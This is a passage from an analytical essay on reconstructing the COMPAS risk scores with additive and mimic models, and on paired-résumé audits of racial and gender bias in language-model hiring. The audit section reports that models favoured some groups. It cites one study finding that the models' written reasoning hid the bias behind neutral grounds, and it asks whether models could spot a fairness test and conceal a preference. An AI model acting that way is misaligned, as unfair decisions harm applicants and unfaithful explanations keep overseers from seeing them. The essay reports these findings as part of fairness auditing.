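On the violence scale, the four years from 18 to 22 lower the score more than the twenty years from 50 to 70.

The method needs three assumptions: the score is additive, no input except the two ages can subtract points, and at nearly every age the file includes someone with no added points. The researchers could check the third assumption against criminal records but not against answers about work or drugs. It seems least likely to hold for the youngest defendants. If nearly every 18-year-old in the jail got some points for lacking a job or a diploma, the boundary would be too high at 18, and part of the steep first segment would reflect education and employment rather than age.

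The boundary also combines the two age terms, because the people on it have the same current age and age at first arrest. The curve may therefore not be the effect of current age alone. The case against the published formula is just as strong, because both age terms in that formula are straight lines, and their sum would be straight too.

The reconstruction and the mimic differ for teenagers. The mimic's curve dips at 18 and 19, while the lowest raw score at each age is highest for those two ages. For instance, few 18-year-olds have had time to develop a history of drug problems, so their unrecorded answers may have added fewer points than those of people in their twenties. A mimic trained without those answers would show a low age effect for teenagers even if COMPAS added the most points for their age. Rudin and colleagues warned about this distortion, although the small number of teenagers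 could also explain the difference.

The curve roughly answers the question that the arrest records left open about Brisha Borden and Vernon Prater. On the general scale, being 18 rather than 41 adds about 1.1 raw points, about twice the typical error of 0.5 in the researchers' predictions of the rest of the score. Age alone would have put Borden well above Prater before other factors are counted.

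### Race after subtracting age

Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each defendant's raw score and tried to predict the remainder from age and criminal history, first without race and then with it. These are the typical errors, in raw points:

| Method | General, without race | General, with race | Violence, without race | Violence, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
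| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. Adding race lowered every error by only 2% to 3%, but a small change in error can accompany a sizeable effect. In the linear model of the general score, race reduced the average squared error by about 0.0125. A yes/no feature can reduce it by at most a quarter of the squared distance between its bars, so the bars must have been at least roughly 0.22 points apart. For a defendant under 33, that gap is equivalent to being four years younger.

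This gap does not show that COMPAS relies directly on race, because race could again be a proxy for unrecorded answers, but it is large enough that "weak" does not mean "negligible" here.

The bent age curve also casts doubt on ProPublica's regression, which sorted defendants into only three age bands. On the reconstructed general curve, a 25-year-old gets nearly 0.9 raw points more than a 45-year-old, but the regression put everyone between those ages in one band. The median black defendant was 27 and the median white defendant 33. If black defendants were also younger within each band, the regression would attribute some of the effect of age to race. Rudin and colleagues therefore call ProPublica's conclusion invalid. A safer conclusion is that the regression overstated the role of race by an unknown amount, since Rudin and colleagues' own models still did slightly better with race than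 without it.

They also argue that age differences alone can produce unequal error rates. For example, a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones. They say in their summary that this rule is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, but the gap for COMPAS was 21 points, and they acknowledge later in the article that COMPAS looks worse.

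Criminal history was a surprisingly poor predictor of what remained of the COMPAS score after the researchers subtracted the effect of age. Some people with long records had very low scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, and scored 1 out of 10 for violence. The researchers suspect typing errors in the questionnaires, but say faults in their own data could also be the cause. If COMPAS does give little weight to criminal records, answers about work and education may affect the score more, which would make indirect reliance on race a greater concern.

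### equivant's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for equivant. They did not defend the straight line, but said that the guide gave a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and that discussing how the model transforms its variables was beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the description was an equation, and that practitioners or reporters might well take it literally too. Jackson and Mendoza's reply does not confirm the bent curve, but it is hard to see why equivant would mention transformations if age entered the formula untransformed.

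The company also objected that the researchers had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. A single arrest can lead to many charges, so counting charges could have hidden the effect of criminal history. When the researchers counted arrests instead, a somewhat clearer lower boundary appeared for the general score. Their claim that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history therefore seems less well supported than their claim about age. It also fits poorly with the mimic's curve for priors, which closely followed the outcomes.

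The other objection was to a check on the age curve. After subtracting the curve, Rudin and colleagues found that adding age to their models barely improved the predictions, and took this as a sign that the subtraction had removed the effect of age. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that all of these models already included age at first arrest, which is correlated with current age. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none. This does not fully answer the objection, because a flexible model could have used age at first arrest to recover any remaining effect of current age.

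Jackson and Mendoza also said that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables and scoring logic. The researchers replied that the person being scored does not have this access. By then, according to the rejoinder, the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

### A range of models instead of one

A mimic is only one of many models that fit the scores about equally well, and another might rely much more or much less on race. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) proposed measuring the full range of that reliance across such models.

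*Model reliance* measures how much a single model depends on one feature. It is the model's average error after that feature's values are shuffled at random among the people in the data, divided by its average error before the shuffling. A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference to the error, and a value of 2 means that it doubles the error. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance among all models of a chosen type that predict nearly as well as a reference model.

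Fisher and colleagues applied this to the COMPAS violence scores of 3,373 black and white defendants. They used a flexible type of regression with five features, and admitted every model whose squared error exceeded the reference model's by no more than about 10%. They shuffled race and sex together, and then age, number of priors and felony charge together:

| Features shuffled | Reference model | Range among good models | 95% confidence interval |
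|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good models don't use race or sex at all, and in the rest, shuffling these two variables raises the squared error by at most 56%. Shuffling age, priors and charge raises it by more than 56% in every good model, though the confidence intervals for the two sets of variables overlap slightly.

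The upper limit of 1.56 still allows a sizable effect of race. Suppose a mimic has a typical error of 2 points, so its average squared error is 4, and half the defendants are black. If its race bars are 2 points apart, shuffling race changes the prediction by 2 points for half the defendants. That adds about 2 to the average squared error, so the model reliance is 6/4, or 1.5. With a typical error of 1.5 points, bars 1.6 points apart would be enough to reach 1.56. The range therefore excludes race and sex as the main ingredients of the score, but it allows a difference that could move a defendant from low to medium risk.

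Applying the range to COMPAS also requires assuming that at least one of the good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on their unrecorded proxies. Nobody can check this without the COMPAS formula. In simulations, Fisher and colleagues found that intervals of this kind held up when the chosen type of model was moderately wrong and failed when it was badly wrong. They also acknowledge that prior convictions can be a proxy for race. Any reliance on race through prior convictions counts towards the second row of the table.

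*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) follows up this work by comparing two defendants from ProPublica's article. Robert Cannon, a black 22-year-old with no priors, had a general score of 6 after an arrest for petty theft. James Rivelli, a white 54-year-old with three priors, had a 3 after an arrest for shoplifting. In the best-fitting model, both age and race raised Cannon's score relative to Rivelli's. In some models whose training loss was at most 2% higher, being black slightly lowered it. In all the models within that 2% limit, age was the most important reason for the gap. The typical error was again about 2.1 points, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a fact about COMPAS.

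### Direct and indirect reliance

None of these studies found a pattern in the scores that only the use of race as an input could explain. Models without race fit the scores almost as well as models with it, and the published list of inputs does not include race, so COMPAS is unlikely to use race directly. The scores alone cannot rule out direct use, because the recorded features leave enough variation unexplained to hide a modest race term. The studies also all use data from the same county, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had used different records.

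The evidence for indirect reliance through age is much stronger. On the reconstructed general curve, age alone gives the median black defendant, who is 27, about 0.34 more raw points than the median white defendant, who is 33. Young people are arrested again more often, which may justify the points, but the points still make the score differ between the groups.

COMPAS may still rely on race indirectly, through the answers about work, education and drugs, but how much is unknown. Such reliance would explain the uneven race bars in the mimic and the small improvement in accuracy when researchers add race. More elaborate curve fitting on the Broward file can't determine whether this happens or how much, because the file doesn't contain the answers. A county that uses COMPAS has its defendants' answers and, according to equivant, the scoring logic. It could calculate how much each input contributes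 to the gap between black and white defendants without reconstructing the model.

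## Additive models trained on the Broward County data

The models that imitate COMPAS were trained on its scores. Other researchers have trained additive models to predict whether the same defendants were arrested again. These models show which recorded facts are associated with a new arrest, not how COMPAS calculates a score. Their bars for race would look much the same if Broward County had never bought COMPAS. Many papers blur this difference by calling ProPublica's file "the COMPAS dataset", recounting the accusations against COMPAS, and then presenting a curve for race without making clear what the model predicts.

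### Arrests or scores

Agarwal and colleagues predicted recidivism, as did Chen and Zhang (2023) in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*. Chen and Zhang used all 7,214 defendants and left out race, sex and the COMPAS score.

Chang and colleagues write about recidivism, but their list of datasets describes this one as "Reoffense risk scores". In their data, 45.51% of 6,172 defendants have the positive label, which matches the rate of new arrests in ProPublica's file, so the label is a new arrest. Of the 6,172 people in that file, 2,809 (45.51%) had a new arrest within two years, while 2,751 (44.57%) had a medium or high score.

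Kim, Choi and Kim (2022), in *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*, call their data a "COMPAS recidivism dataset", but their appendix defines the label as 1 for a medium or high COMPAS score and 0 for a low one, so their model is trained to imitate COMPAS rather than to predict recidivism.

*Sparse Neural Additive Model* (2022) does not say which label its model predicts. The label can't be two-year recidivism, because that is one of the features the model selected, and the only obvious alternative is the score category. The accuracy fits this reading, since the sparse model is right 75.6% of the time, while Chen and Zhang's models, which predict arrests, are right about 66% of the time.

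| Study | Label | Race among the inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | New arrest | Yes | 0.737 |
| Chang and colleagues | New arrest | Yes | 0.742 to 0.745 for the six best models |
| Chen and Zhang | New arrest | No | 0.715 to 0.717 |
| Kim and colleagues | Medium or high COMPAS score | Yes | 0.832 |
| *Sparse Neural Additive Model* | Probably the COMPAS score category | Yes | 0.745 |

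COMPAS follows fixed rules, so its scores are easier to predict than arrests. Therefore, the AUC of 0.832 doesn't show that the higher-order model is better than the others. The sparse model's AUC is lower than I would expect for a model of the score, possibly because it was computed from yes/no predictions instead of probabilities.

The share of positive labels also shows that both Chang and colleagues and Chen and Zhang used ProPublica's file without correcting the mistake that Barenstein reported in 2019. Their data therefore contain too many people with new arrests. This mainly raises each model's constant, but it could also distort a curve if the extra people differ from the rest.

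### The race curve in a neural additive model

Agarwal and colleagues trained 100 neural additive models on recidivism data and drew all 100 versions of each curve on one graph to show where the models agree. The race curve was higher for black defendants than for white or Asian ones. The researchers say that both the model and the recidivism data may be racially biased.

The curve shows that black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants with otherwise similar records. Heavier policing could produce this pattern, as could circumstances the file doesn't record, such as unemployment. The curve doesn't show whether COMPAS adds points for race.

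The researchers then trained a version with two outputs, one for women and one for men. Each feature gets several small networks, and each output uses its own weighted sum of them, so the sexes can share a curve or have different ones. These are the AUCs:

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | 0.716 | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| Separate outputs | 0.723 | 0.737 | 0.739 |

The improvements are smaller than the variation between test samples, which had a standard deviation of 0.026 for women and 0.009 for men in the first model. Agarwal and colleagues also say the first model is as accurate as black-box models. The comparison they cite covers four other datasets, but Chang and colleagues' results on the Broward data support the claim. Boosted trees that can combine features reached 0.745, no better than the best additive models, and a random forest reached only 0.674.

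Most of the curves for women and men were similar. But the severity of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women, and their race curve was lower for black defendants and higher for white and Hispanic ones than the men's. The original race curve mostly described men, who make up 81% of the data, so someone who read only that curve would wrongly apply the men's racial gap to women. The women's race curve is uncertain in places, since ProPublica's file of 6,172 people includes only 82 Hispanic women.

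Agarwal and colleagues propose training the model with race and then setting the race curve to zero, as in one of the methods that Yang and Dobbie tested on bail data, instead of leaving race out from the start. They expect the AUC to fall but don't report by how much. The drop is probably small, because Chang and colleagues found that removing race before training raised the prediction loss by only 0.1%. The benefit may be small for the same reason. The curve for prior offences would remain, along with any police bias in the earlier arrests.

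### Two successors that modelled the score

The higher-order model of Kim and colleagues multiplies the outputs of the feature networks, so it can represent combinations of features. They trained it on data from 11,742 people, using only four features, including race and sex. Deleting the race network removes the race curve and every combination that involves race. The deletion lowered the AUC from 0.832 to 0.817.

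Kim and colleagues also report a disparate-impact ratio for black defendants against each of the other groups. This ratio is usually defined as one group's rate of favourable predictions divided by another's, so 1 means equality. Against white defendants, it rose from 0.40 to 0.55. They call the result a fair model, but the deletion closed only a quarter of the gap to equality. The rest of the difference comes from the remaining features. The deletion also lowered accuracy, but accuracy here measures how well the model imitates COMPAS, not how well it predicts arrests.

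*Sparse Neural Additive Model* adds a penalty that makes the model drop whole features. The penalty is λ Σ‖Θj‖, where ‖Θj‖ is the overall size of the weights in the network for feature j. When λ is large enough, every weight in an unhelpful network becomes zero and the feature's curve is exactly flat. On the Broward data, the model kept 5 of 13 features without losing accuracy: prior offences, age (apparently as two features), two-year recidivism and whether the defendant was African American.

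The model's use of race, the last feature, doesn't establish that COMPAS is racially biased, though the researchers take it as a clear demonstration. The model also kept two-year recidivism, which COMPAS can't have used as an input because it scored people before the new arrests happened. The model probably kept two-year recidivism because it is correlated with things that COMPAS did use but the file lacks, such as answers about work and drugs. It could have kept race for the same reason.

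Sex is not among the five features, although women had higher scores than comparable men in two other models of the same scores, ProPublica's regression and the mimic by Tan and colleagues. If sex was one of the 13 inputs, the penalty removed this effect.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about race

Chang and colleagues trained nine kinds of additive model on six features from the Broward County data. Six of the models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, with standard deviations of about 0.015 over five runs, so these six can't be ranked by accuracy.

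Their curves nevertheless support different conclusions. A spline model showed a strong effect of race. An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) that the researchers modified to choose the best feature at each step showed almost none. A third method, the fused lasso, gives every value of a feature its own weight and penalises differences between neighbouring weights, which tends to produce curves with flat stretches. It also showed an effect of race, but none of length of stay in jail. In the spline model, risk rose steeply with length of stay, though Chang and colleagues warn that splines are overconfident where data are sparse.

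The most useful comparison is between the standard EBM, which cycles through the features, and the modified version, called best-first. They use the same software and differ mainly in the order in which they fit the features. The bars for race and sex were clearly uneven in the standard EBM and flat or nearly flat in the best-first version.

### How the order of fitting hides an effect

An invented example shows how this happens. Half of the defendants are in group A and half are in group B. In group A, 80% have a prior arrest, compared with 20% in group B. The label is a numerical risk rating. In a fully fitted model, a prior arrest adds 0.60 points to the predicted rating and being in group A adds 0.06.

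Before training, people with a prior arrest average 0.64 points more than people without one, and group A averages 0.42 more than group B. Best-first boosting therefore starts with prior arrests. Each step on prior arrests also shrinks the unexplained gap between the groups, because most people with a prior arrest are in group A. Boosting starts to use group membership only when the arrest bars are 0.54 apart, after 97% of the possible reduction in squared error. Boosting normally stops when the error on held-out data no longer improves, and if it stops here, the group bars are exactly level.

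Boosting that cycles through the features changes the group bars from the first round, while the unexplained gap between the groups is still large. If it stops at the same accuracy, it has given group membership too much of the credit:

| | Distance between arrest bars | Distance between group bars | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fitted | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Best feature first | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
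| Cycling | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

Best-first boosting hides the small direct effect, while cycling makes it look nearly three times as large. With longer training, both estimates would approach 0.06. Cycling is therefore better for detecting a direct effect, but the height of its bars can exaggerate the effect's size. The two models differ less in the gap between the groups' average scores, and even the best-first model, whose bars are level, scores group A well above group B.

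The neural additive models of Agarwal and colleagues probably behave more like the cycling version, because their training randomly switched off feature networks. This tends to spread an effect over correlated features.

Chang and colleagues say there is no easy way to judge which model is closer to the causal truth. They also devised a measure of how widely a model spreads its predictions over its features. It starts with only the constant, adds back the most useful curves one at a time, and records how quickly the error falls. On the Broward data, the measure was 17.0 for the best-first model, 17.2 for the fused lasso and 18.3 for the standard EBM. The fused lasso is nearly as sparse as the best-first model but shows an effect of race, so nobody could have detected the flat race bars from this measure.

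### Losses by group

Chang and colleagues also compared prediction losses by group. The loss for one person is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693. The last three columns show the change relative to the standard EBM:

| Group | Number | Loss, standard EBM | Best-first | Race removed before training | Sex removed before training |
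|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,172 | 0.586 | +0.5% | +0.1% | +0.2% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | +0.7% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.2% |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | +1.5% | +0.3% | +1.0% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | +6.5% | +6.1% | −1.1% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | −2.3% | +1.4% | −5.3% |
| Women | 1,175 | 0.564 | +0.8% | −0.3% | +1.0% |

They conclude that models using few features can be unfair to small groups. The 6.5% increase in loss for Asian defendants is weaker support than it looks, because it amounts to a total of 0.93 over 31 people. One person could account for all of it, if the standard model gave that person's actual outcome a probability of 50% and the best-first model gave it 20%. If the losses come from the test sets, which held 15% of the data, each run included about five Asian defendants and one or two Native Americans.

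For the 11 Native Americans, the best-first model predicted outcomes better than the standard one, and removing sex improved the predictions even more. Chang and colleagues suggest that the best-first model did better because it gave little weight to sex, but with only 11 people, chance is enough to explain the result. In their census data, which provide better evidence, the best-first model raised the loss by 5% overall and by 19% for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "Other".

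The figures for the two largest groups in Broward are more reliable. The best-first model was slightly worse for black defendants and no worse for white ones. The flat race bars can't explain much of the difference for black defendants, because removing race hardly changed their loss. Removing sex raised their loss by 0.6%, nearly as much as best-first fitting did, and slightly improved the predictions for white defendants. This would make sense if sex made more difference to arrests among black defendants than among white ones, as the separate curves of Agarwal and colleagues also suggest. The hidden effect of sex may therefore have worsened the predictions more than the hidden effect of race did.

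### How large an effect can a good model hide?

An inspector can also examine all sufficiently accurate models, not just a few fitted ones, as Fisher and colleagues did for the COMPAS violence scores. In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2020) plot each of these models as a point that represents how much it relies on each feature. The plot also shows what a model must rely on instead if it relies little on race. If the models that rely little on race all rely heavily on prior offences, the cloud of points slopes downwards.

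Dong and Rudin illustrate this with a thought experiment in which discrimination makes young or black people more likely to be found guilty. Good models of recidivism might then rely mainly on race, age or criminal history, so finding one that relies on race wouldn't show that predicting recidivism requires it. They suggest that if some good models don't rely on race or sex, a court should use one of those, because the loss of accuracy is negligible.

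This advice is risky in the paper's example, because a model that replaces race with criminal history would use records that discrimination had distorted.

A rough calculation shows how much a good model could hide in Broward. Suppose someone moves the race bars a distance d away from their best position and refits the other curves. The average loss then rises by about:

½ × v × s(1 − s) × (1 − R²) × d²

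Here v is the average of p(1 − p) over the predicted probabilities p, s is one group's share of the people, and R² is the share of the variation in race that the other features explain. For the 5,278 black and white defendants, s is 0.60 and v is about 0.2. The loss differs by about half a percent between the standard and best-first EBMs. If R² is 10%, a rise of half a percent corresponds to a distance of 0.36 between the bars, which multiplies the odds of a new arrest by 1.4. A model could miss an effect of this size and still look almost as accurate as the best one.

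The standard error of the distance between the bars is about 0.07, from the formula 1/√(N × v × s(1 − s) × (1 − R²)), where N is the number of people. An ordinary significance test would therefore easily detect bars 0.36 apart. Broward has enough black and white defendants to reveal a moderate effect. The additive models disagree about race because their fitting methods treat small effects differently and the AUC is too insensitive to distinguish between the models. When Chang and colleagues removed race, the loss rose by 0.1%, which by the same formula suggests bars about 0.16 apart. That distance would raise the odds of a new arrest by a factor of 1.2. This estimate is uncertain, and it concerns arrests, not crimes.

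For rarer features, there may be too little data to determine which curve is right. Chen and Zhang found that an ordinary neural additive model gave juvenile misdemeanours much more weight than juvenile felonies. They trained a second model with a penalty for any point at which the misdemeanour curve rose faster than the felony curve, and increased the penalty until no such points remained. The second model had an AUC of 0.717, against 0.715 for the first. Few defendants had more than one juvenile charge of either kind, so accuracy could not show which model was right.

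Chen and Zhang prefer the second model on moral grounds, arguing that treating misdemeanours as worse than felonies is unjust and sets bad incentives. The choice of model would matter to someone like Brisha Borden, whose record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours. Neither model has bars for race, because Chen and Zhang excluded race from the start.

### Testing whether a method would have found the effect

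An inspector should therefore fit several models, including one that cycles through the features, one that picks the best feature first, and a spline. Results from Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) suggest that a good spline model need not be less accurate. If the race bars are uneven in every model, the finding doesn't depend on the fitting method. If they are flat in one and uneven in another, as in Broward, the inspector can add an unpenalised race term and calculate its confidence interval.

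On six medical and retail datasets, Chang and colleagues kept the real features but generated new labels from known curves, then checked how well each method recovered those curves. Each method tended to do best on curves of its own type. Tree-based models showed a jump in risk at a blood pressure of 225 when the true curve was smooth. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better, the average worst-case scores were 54 for the fused lasso, 52 for ordinary boosted trees, 38 for the standard EBM, 35 for splines and 23 for the best-first EBM. Ordinary boosted trees pick the best feature at each step, as the best-first EBM does, but they scored higher than the standard EBM, which cycles through the features. These tests therefore don't show that cycling generally recovers the true curves better.

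The same technique can test a flat race curve. An inspector could simulate new arrests for the real defendants, using a model with race bars 0.36 apart, and fit the additive model to the simulated data. If the race curve is flat again, the method can't detect an effect of that size, and the flat curve on the real arrests is no reason to rule one out.

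## Controlled experiments on résumé screening

Additive models of the Broward records gave conflicting results for race, partly because race, age and criminal history are correlated among real defendants. An experimenter who writes the job applications can remove such correlations. In a paired-résumé experiment, two applications are identical except for one cue, usually a name that most people associate with one race or sex. If the decisions differ in one direction more often than expected by chance, the cue caused the difference.

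Economists developed the method to test human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses two American experiments as benchmarks. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in a study published in 2004, found that applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5% rate for black names. In the newer experiment, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

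Software is easier to test than an employer because an experimenter can submit thousands of pairs of résumés at little cost. But a paired experiment detects only direct reliance on the cue that the experimenter changes. A tool that does not use names would pass a test that varied only names, even if it marked people down for lacking a hobby that mostly men list. To detect the penalty in Amazon's tool, an experimenter would have had to include the word "women's" in only one of two otherwise identical résumés.

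### Biographies without gender words

In *Bias in Bios*, an early large experiment on text of this kind, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They trained three kinds of model to predict each person's occupation from the biography without its first sentence, which stated the occupation. The simplest was a logistic regression over the words that appeared, so it was an additive model with one pair of bars per word for each occupation.

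This model correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and 11.6% of those it correctly identified. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the worse the model did at identifying them compared with men. A recruiter who used such a model to search for candidates would therefore get a list with an even greater gender imbalance than the occupation itself.

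In a controlled experiment, De-Arteaga and colleagues then removed first names and swapped the other gender words, such as "she" and "he", leaving the rest of each biography unchanged. The swap changed the predicted occupation for 5.5% of biographies in the logistic regression, 4.6% in a neural network, and 12.2% in a model that averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words). For example, the logistic regression had labelled some female rappers as models, but labelled them as rappers once their biographies said "he".

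Next they deleted the first names and eleven gender words and retrained all the models. Accuracy stayed about the same and the gaps between men and women shrank, but in some occupations they remained large. On a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, new models could still correctly predict a person's sex from the remaining text 65.5% to 68.2% of the time.

In every occupation, the neural network also gave more weight to the word "women" after the deletion than before. Theory predicts this when developers delete an attribute before training, and the word is almost the same as the one Amazon's insiders named. The evidence comes from attention weights, which are only a rough guide to what drives a prediction. On biographies that still contained "she", the retrained network gave that word more weight than the original network had, although it had been trained without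 it. The embeddings, which came from other text, already placed "she" near words like "women".

### Language models that rank résumés

Newer screening tools can use language models trained on general text instead of one company's hiring records. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three such models that turn documents into embeddings. They put different names on 554 real résumés, measured how closely each résumé's embedding matched those of 571 job descriptions, and shortlisted the top 10%. They ran one test for each combination of model and occupation.

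White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than black men's names in every test.

The results depended heavily on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan first picked white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the black men's names, to mirror the American population. When they instead picked white names as common as the black names, the result reversed, with black names doing better in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%. So some of the apparent effect of race was an effect of how rare the names were. An employer's real applicants would differ in both race and how common their names are, so the first result may still describe what would happen to them, but it doesn't isolate race as the cause.

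A percentage of tests also doesn't measure the size of the gap in each. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes both original researchers, reanalyzed the data and compared white and black men's shares of the top 50 places in one model's rankings. They divided the lower selection rate by the higher one. The ratio averaged 0.763 and fell below 0.8, an American rule of thumb for disparate impact, in 55% of cases. It fell below two-thirds in 21%.

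Even the 55% should be compared with the rate expected by chance. The ratio ignores which group is ahead, and it would fall below 0.8 in 48% of random draws of 50 people from a large pool split evenly between two groups. The consistent direction of the original tests is better evidence of bias than the number of low ratios.

### Fourteen chatbots as hiring managers

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models that answer in words. They took 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for nearly every one. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. Using a fixed prompt, the researchers instructed each model to act as an HR manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a candidate a phone screen, considering one candidate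 at a time. They tested each model on 24,024 pairs. For 13 of the models, they also compared men with women in 48,048 pairs.

Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, answered yes for only the white candidate in 953 pairs and for only the black candidate in 443. The difference is 510 of 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. In 94% of the pairs, changing the name did not change the answer.

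These are the results for eight of the models, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers favour white candidates or men:

| Model | Release | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 (1.82 to 2.43) | +1.92 (1.71 to 2.13) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (−0.73 to 0.02) | −5.80 (−6.12 to −5.48) |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 (−0.87 to −0.35) | −1.85 (−2.04 to −1.65) |
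| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 (−3.50 to −2.51) | −0.84 (−1.18 to −0.52) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) | −0.53 (−0.72 to −0.34) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 (−1.42 to −0.66) | −2.12 (−2.41 to −1.82) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (−0.48 to 0.21) | +0.11 (−0.14 to 0.35) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 (−1.91 to −1.29) | −0.67 (−0.91 to −0.43) |

Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured black candidates and none significantly favoured white ones. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. In the sex comparison, ten of the 12 newer models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers caused the reversal through later training meant to make models behave well. They did not test this explanation, and the comparison includes only one older model, but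 the agreement among the newer ones is hard to attribute to chance.

They also write that GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers. That comparison is unreliable because the model's answer was yes for 91% of candidates, while employers call back only a small fraction. Log-odds, the unit of an additive model's curves for yes/no decisions, account for the base rate. On that scale, the model's gap is about 0.26, compared with about 0.44 for the employers in the 2004 experiment. The ranking of the models also changes. Llama-3.1-8B has the largest race gap in points, but its gap in log-odds is 0.12, less than half that of GPT-3.5-turbo.

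### Why audits disagree

Other audits from 2025 and 2026 found larger gaps, smaller ones or none. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no bias when models received a simple prompt with an instruction not to discriminate. Adding realistic details, such as a company's name, its description of its culture, and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, even with the instruction still in place. The gaps always favoured black candidates and women. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding grounds and did not reveal the bias.

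In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked eighteen language models to rate applicants for a management job from 0 to 100, and stated each applicant's race and sex outright. On average, black applicants scored 1.14 points higher than white applicants, and women scored 0.37 points higher than men.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used names as cues and had five recent models judge applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes/no decisions, and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) also reports no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender for any of its models.

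Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a finding. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings favoured black names by 0.047 points (interval 0.002 to 0.092). The other recent audits found an effect in the same direction, and this one failed only the stricter standard for multiple comparisons. Their yes/no decisions showed no such advantage, with a gap of −0.2 percentage points (interval −0.5 to 0.2).

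Differences between models explain more of it, since Gao and colleagues got gaps from +2.12 to −3.01 with a single design. But they can't explain all of it, since *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two earlier résumé audits that got different results from the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias. The other found neither, though it found discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

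The format of the test also affects the rankings. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places, about as much as any demographic effect they measured. When the four candidates had identical applications and differed only in the race their names suggested, every model ranked all four as tied. These ties may just mean that the applications were the same, rather than that the models detected a fairness test and hid a preference, because the models also tied every group whose members differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The researchers therefore relied on groups with applications of varying quality, where the models' responses rarely mentioned, unprompted, that the request was a test of bias.

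The researchers also caught an error in one of their own checks. Different wording seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 points for black names, but the black and white names had ended up on different applications. When the researchers compared names on matching applications, the penalty shrank to 0.01.

I think recent chatbots tend to favour black and female applicants slightly in simple tests. The size of this preference varies by model and can grow considerably in a realistic prompt. The results for embedding models are a separate matter, because those models rank differently and were trained differently.

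### Fitting effect curves to an experiment

A language model has no ready-made curve for each feature, but an experimenter can vary several features of a résumé independently, collect the model's scores, and fit an additive model to them. The additive model is a mimic model, like the imitations of COMPAS, but here the experimenter knows every input and has made sure that none are correlated. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) uses this kind of design, with data from a European freelance marketplace, to estimate how much weight a language model gives to each attribute of a candidate.

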